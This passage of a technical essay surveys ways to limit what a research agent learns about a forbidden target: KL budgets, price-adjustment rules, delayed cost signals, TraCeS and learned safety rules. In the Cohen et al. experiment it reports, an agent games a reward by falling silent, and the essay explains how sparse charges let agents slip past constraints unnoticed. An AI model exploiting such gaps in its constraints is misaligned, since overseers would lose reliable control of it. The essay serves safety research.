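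The best practical evidence on whether to use a charge or a cap comes from a different kind of limit. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a language model while limiting how far its behaviour could move from that of the original model. They first used the usual fixed charge for each piece of text. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the charge no longer restrained it. When they raised the charge enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. They then switched to a network built so that it could not exceed a set budget for the whole conversation. This was one team working on one task, but a research agent would face the same problem whenever an unexpected discovery was worth far more than the designers had allowed for.

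### When a small allowance is enough

The rest of that work is a warning about small budgets. The limit on the language model is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities for actions, whereas the charge compares two sets of beliefs about T. Developers use limits like this to keep a trained model close to a base policy, a model that imitates people, in the hope that the trained model will not do anything people wouldn't do.

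Cohen and colleagues prove that this can fail even with a small divergence. Their base policy is an ideal predictor trained on the actions of trusted humans. When something unprecedented happens, the humans might not go on as before, so the predictor has to give some weight to the program "act like these humans until this event, then do whatever maximizes the reward". If that program is 30 bits longer than one that only imitates the humans, it gets at least 2⁻³⁰ times as much weight. An agent can then adopt the program with a divergence of about 30 bits in total, no matter how long it acts. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

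In the experiment, the agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. Switching to silence used much of the budget at the start, and staying silent afterwards used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence, but less completely. A language model comparing transcripts preferred the original model's to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

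Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence rarer, even though the average divergence per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per step, which supports adding up the charge over a whole run.

The theorem assumes a predictor that no computer could run. The failure in the experiment, a silent teacher, is mild, and the experiment doesn't confirm every part of the argument, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But it shows fairly convincingly that an agent can make a lasting change in behaviour while incurring only a small initial charge.

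In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) interpret limiting divergence and stopping training early as limits on how much an agent learns about its environment, which suggests a close connection to a charge for learning. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some level of constraint lets an agent do better than one that knows nothing, even if its reward describes the designers' wishes very poorly. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that level, and they acknowledge that constraints also reduce what an AI can achieve. Their limit covers everything the agent learns, so it would restrict harmless research as much as research on T.

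A small budget for learning about T may still be useful, despite the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. An agent that learns 1 bit about the ten-digit code has only about a 1-in-500 chance of guessing it. But the budget does nothing to stop harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on T.

The two cases are most alike in the role of the predictor. An agent can adopt a behaviour with little divergence if that behaviour is fairly likely under the base policy, just as it can learn a forbidden answer for a small charge if that answer is fairly likely under the reference predictor.

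Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that it has under any model of the humans that still fits the evidence reasonably well. A behaviour that the humans would never choose then gets a probability of zero, as long as the correct model is among them. Designers of a charge could likewise use several reference predictors and take the lowest prior that any of them gives to each forbidden answer. If three predictors gave the true code priors of 1/8, 1/64 and 1/1,024, an agent that became certain of the code would be charged 10 bits, compared with 3 bits under the first predictor alone.

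This kind of caution can leave an agent with nothing it is allowed to do. Cohen and colleagues have their agent ask a human for help when that happens. They have not found a practical way to build the cautious policy for large models.

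## Charges that arrive late and rarely

Training works best when charges are frequent and come soon after the steps that cause them. Neither condition holds when a target comes in pieces. In the earlier example, ten strings give the ten-digit code only when combined, so by the chain rule the agent is charged nothing for the first nine strings and 10 bits for the last.

Suppose training consists of many episodes, each a complete research project with a new code, and the agent reads each string with probability 1/2. It then reads all ten in one episode out of 1,024, and the average charge is about 0.01 bits per episode. Training programs usually update an agent after a batch of episodes. The chance that a batch of 256 shows no charge at all is

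(1 − 1/1,024)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.78

In nearly four batches out of five, then, the agent's training data contain no sign that the strings are connected to the code.

The charge may not stay rare. If the strings are useful for ordinary work, training on those batches leads the agent to read more strings. Once it reads each string with probability 0.7, one episode in 35 reveals the code, 29 times the earlier rate.

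### The price between violations

Designers who use a price usually adjust it after every batch. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the standard rule in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026):

new λ = max(0, λ + α(C − b))

Here C is the batch's average charge, b is the budget and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 10 and the budget is 0.005 bits per episode, about half of what the agent actually learns on average. The table shows how the price changes from a starting value of 1.

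| Batch | Episodes that reveal the code | Average charge (bits) | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.039 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |

The price falls for four batches even though the agent is over budget throughout, and it rises only after an episode has revealed the code.

On average, the rule still raises the price, as it should, by about 0.05 per batch. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that under such a rule the long-run average cost meets the limit if the price grows more slowly than the number of updates. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) likewise describes a guarantee of reaching the best policy in the limit of infinite data. Under either guarantee, some episodes along the way can still reveal information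 about a forbidden target. A cruder rule might add 0.01 to the price after an episode with a charge and subtract 0.01 after any other. With charges this rare, the cruder rule would lower a price of 1 to zero in about a hundred episodes.

The penalty weight lags even when costs are common. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard rule adds up past violations, so the weight tends to overshoot and oscillate. They damped the oscillations by adding terms that respond to the current violation and its trend. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a newer controller that includes both earlier rules as special cases. But these controllers also rely on measured costs, which are all zero in four silent batches.

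Silent batches also make the agent look safer than it is. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses updates made with a delayed price and finds that an agent within its limit can gain reward by using up the remaining safety margin. In our example, the measured margin after a silent batch equals the entire budget, but the true margin is negative.

Raising the charge may not be enough, because the agent also has to learn which steps to avoid. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes simulated navigation tasks in which a robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so most updates give the robot little information about near misses. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), one group of methods for a similar task earned almost no reward however strictly the researchers penalized cost, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes still averaged 8 to 17 times the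 budget.

### Learning that cannot be taken back

A revealing episode does no harm during training with planted codes, but with a real hazard, even one is what the designers wanted to prevent. A realized charge can't remove the answer from the agent's memory.

The odds also change if the strings stay the same and the agent keeps its notes from one episode to the next. By the end of the fourth episode, it has a 52% chance of having read all ten strings at least once. The 10-bit charge occurs once, when the agent has read them all. After that it has nothing left to learn about the code, so every later batch has a charge of zero and the price falls, even though the agent knows the code.

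A program with a complete record could refuse the tenth string in advance, as described earlier. The methods below are for cases where it can't, perhaps because no one can judge a project until it has finished.

### From one verdict to a charge for every step

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, train agents from labels that say only whether a run stayed within an acceptable limit. The agent knows neither what the limit is nor which steps count towards it. A neural network called the violation estimator reads the run one step at a time and estimates the probability that no violation has happened yet. It writes this probability as a product:

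P(no violation by step t) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₜ

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 if the step added little evidence of a violation and near 0 if the probability dropped sharply at that step. Training adjusts the factors until their product matches the labels.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step gets a charge of −ln fₜ. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10, their charges are 0.01, 0.02 and 2.30, and the third accounts for nearly all of the total. The designers choose the share of runs, d, that should be acceptable, and the agent must keep its average total charge below −ln d. Low and colleagues used d = 0.9, which gives a limit of 0.105. An ordinary constrained training method can then use these charges as if someone had measured them.

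As the agent changes, the estimator needs new labels. The system requests them for the runs whose estimated total charge is most uncertain relative to its size, then retrains the estimator.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. A robot had to run fast without breaking a speed limit in four tasks, circle an area without crossing a boundary in another four, and run down an avenue between two boundaries in the rest. The hidden limit on cost was 25 units per episode. The table counts the tasks in which each method's average cost, over repeated training runs, was within that limit.

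| Method | What it knew | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian (standard price rule) | True costs and the limit | 7 of 12 |
| CPPO-PID (the controller from Stooke and colleagues) | True costs and the limit | 11 of 12 |
| RLSF (learns costs from feedback) | The limit | 7 of 8 |
| C-T (simple network that guesses costs and limit) | Neither | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 |

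TraCeS did better than methods with more information partly because those methods stay close to the limit and sometimes end up just above it. It also gave up some reward. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, it earned 2,885, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,313. TraCeS used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task, fewer than C-T on ten of the 12 tasks.

Besides a verdict at the end of each run, the labels in these tests recorded whether a violation had happened by each checkpoint, every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every 5 in the shorter ones. The test closest to a charge that arrives late used 5,000 end-of-run labels and no checkpoints, and its results were mixed. TraCeS stayed within the limit on two of four tasks. Its average cost was 26.6 on the third, just over the limit, and 50.8 on the fourth.

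None of the tests covers a charge that is also very rare. TraCeS worked with as few as 1,000 labelled runs, but if the agent reads each of our strings half the time, there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 episodes reveals the code. The estimator would then have nothing to learn from. The setting d = 0.9 is far too loose for a dangerous secret, since it allows a violation in one run out of ten.

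### Beliefs that swing back

TraCeS assumes that violations are irreversible, so no later step can make a rejected run acceptable. That assumption suits an agent that has read the whole code, but not always one that weighs uncertain evidence.

Suppose the agent must never be more than 85% sure of a yes/no answer, and it uses the earlier test, which is right 90% of the time. The first reading makes the agent 90% sure, which breaks the rule. In 18% of runs, the second reading conflicts with the first and the agent returns to even odds. If the labels describe what the agent believes now, these runs change from rejected to acceptable.

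The estimator can't represent that, because no factor can exceed 1. Suppose there are 100 runs with a label after each reading. All 100 break the rule after the first reading, and 18 are acceptable after the second. For those 18, the estimator's best fit is the same probability of no violation at both points, 18/118, or about 15%. The estimated probability of a violation would still be about 85% after the second, conflicting reading, although the agent no longer knows anything about the answer.

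The designers could instead reject every run in which the agent's confidence *ever* passed 85%. Violations would then be irreversible by definition, and the rule makes sense if the agent might act on the answer while it is sure. But applying that label requires knowing the agent's confidence at every step, and a program with that information can already find where the agent crossed the limit. TraCeS is more useful when a reviewer can recognize a bad outcome but can't trace how the agent got there.

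### Predicting the charge

Another approach is to predict the charge before it arrives, using a critic like the one in the wearable-device system. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safe training methods usually have separate critics for reward and cost.

Suppose the agent considers the ten strings in order and has an even chance of reading each remaining string. The table shows what a perfect critic would predict. The last column shows how much the latest string raised the prediction.

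| Strings read so far, with none skipped | Predicted charge (bits) | Rise due to the latest string (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |

If the agent skips a string, the prediction drops to zero. This is close to ideal, because early strings carry almost no penalty and the warning grows as the agent approaches the code.

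A real critic has to learn these numbers from episodes that nearly always end with no charge, and it tends to underestimate them. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain that an agent trying to reduce cost picks the action with the lowest *estimated* cost, which is often one that the critic has underestimated. For instance, suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.75. The researchers also compared critics' predictions with the actual costs over 1,000 episodes and found that the predictions were consistently too low.

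Their remedy stores unsafe situations the agent recently visited and adds a cost whenever it gets close to one again. This reduced violations in their experiments. For the ten strings, though, the memory would be empty until the agent had learned the code at least once.

In an earlier paper, *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) shared out rewards that arrive at the end of a task among the steps that came before. They proved that a standard learning method, which passes value back one step at a time, can need exponentially more updates as the delay grows. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final reward at every step and gives each step the change in that prediction. Adding it to a standard method sped up learning on 32 of 52 Atari games and slowed it on the other 20. They warn that errors in the predictions can create spurious rewards.

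Gelo and colleagues applied RUDDER to costs. In their setting, a monitor stops a run at the first violation, and that stop is the only label. Their method spreads the resulting cost over the earlier steps and adds a correction at the end to keep the total the same. The best policy under a given budget therefore stays the same, even if the method's network predicts badly. Spreading the cost does change how easily a critic can learn, because the critic now receives costs throughout the run.

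Gelo and colleagues tested this on simulated highway driving and a robot arm that had to avoid a hazardous region. Violations fell roughly fivefold with no statistically significant loss of reward. But the network learned from 5,000 recorded episodes per task, produced by policies trained to ignore safety, so it had many violations to learn from. They also caution that the method finds steps that tend to precede a violation, which may not be the steps that cause it. If our agent usually tidied its notes before reading the last string, the method could attribute part of the violation to the tidying.

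### Rules inferred from a single bit

A language model may need far fewer examples, because it can reason about what went wrong. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave language agents a task, a visible reward and an unexplained warning whenever a step was dangerous. After every few episodes, the model reviewed what had happened and rewrote a short list of rules for itself, with no change to its weights.

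The tests used five small gridworlds and five office-style tasks described in text, such as migrating a database. In one gridworld, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. After one round of three episodes, the agent had worked out that approaching the box from the north was dangerous and approaching it from the west was safe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the third and last round was zero in all five gridworlds. Both models tested got zero warnings in all five text tasks.

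Agents that reviewed only their rewards could get worse. In a boat race where going the wrong way was harmful, one agent's hidden safety score fell from 20, the best possible, to −10 within two rounds. A research agent that reflects on batches that brought no charge might similarly conclude that reading every string is good practice.

Gallego also tried giving only one bit per episode, which is closer to a late charge. In the three gridworlds with detailed results, the agents ended up equally safe, though sometimes a round later. False alarms on half of the harmless steps lowered the average score by 15%, and by 59% in the worst gridworld. Gallego did not test delayed or missed warnings, which matter more here. Each gridworld used nine episodes, and that many would have less than a 1% chance of including one that revealed our code.

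People can read and correct the written rules. But like a published list of hazards, a rule such as "never read all ten of these files" shows readers where to find the secret.

### Charging early or waiting

One response to late charges is to charge the agent for each string as it reads it. At 1 bit per string, the charge would average 5 bits per episode, 512 times what the agent learns about the code. If the charge for a string exceeded its value to the agent, the agent would stop reading all of them, even though skipping any one would keep the code hidden.

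TraCeS mostly avoids this mistake. Low and colleagues note that a step gets little blame if similar steps are also common in acceptable runs. Out of 1,024 typical episodes, about 512 include the third string, and 511 of those are harmless, so the third string by itself would get little blame. A well-trained estimator that took the earlier steps into account would assign nearly all the blame to whichever string completed the set.

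Protection then depends on catching that one step. An alarm that sounds earlier leaves more room for error but interrupts more ordinary research:

| Strings held when the alarm sounds | Episodes interrupted, per 1,024 | Of these, episodes that would have revealed the code |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 638 | 1 |
| 7 | 176 | 1 |
| 8 | 56 | 1 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

An alarm at eight or nine strings looks like a reasonable compromise here. A good cost critic would work similarly, since its predictions stay low until the agent is close to incurring a charge.

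But the table depends on someone knowing that there are ten strings and which files contain them. In the experiments, the researchers could also specify the danger exactly, as a speed limit, a collision or a box in a corner, because they used control tasks and small simulated worlds. In scientific research, often nobody knows which findings will combine into something dangerous until an agent has combined them. The designers would then have to guess which early steps to charge for, and the late charge would come after the agent had made the discovery.
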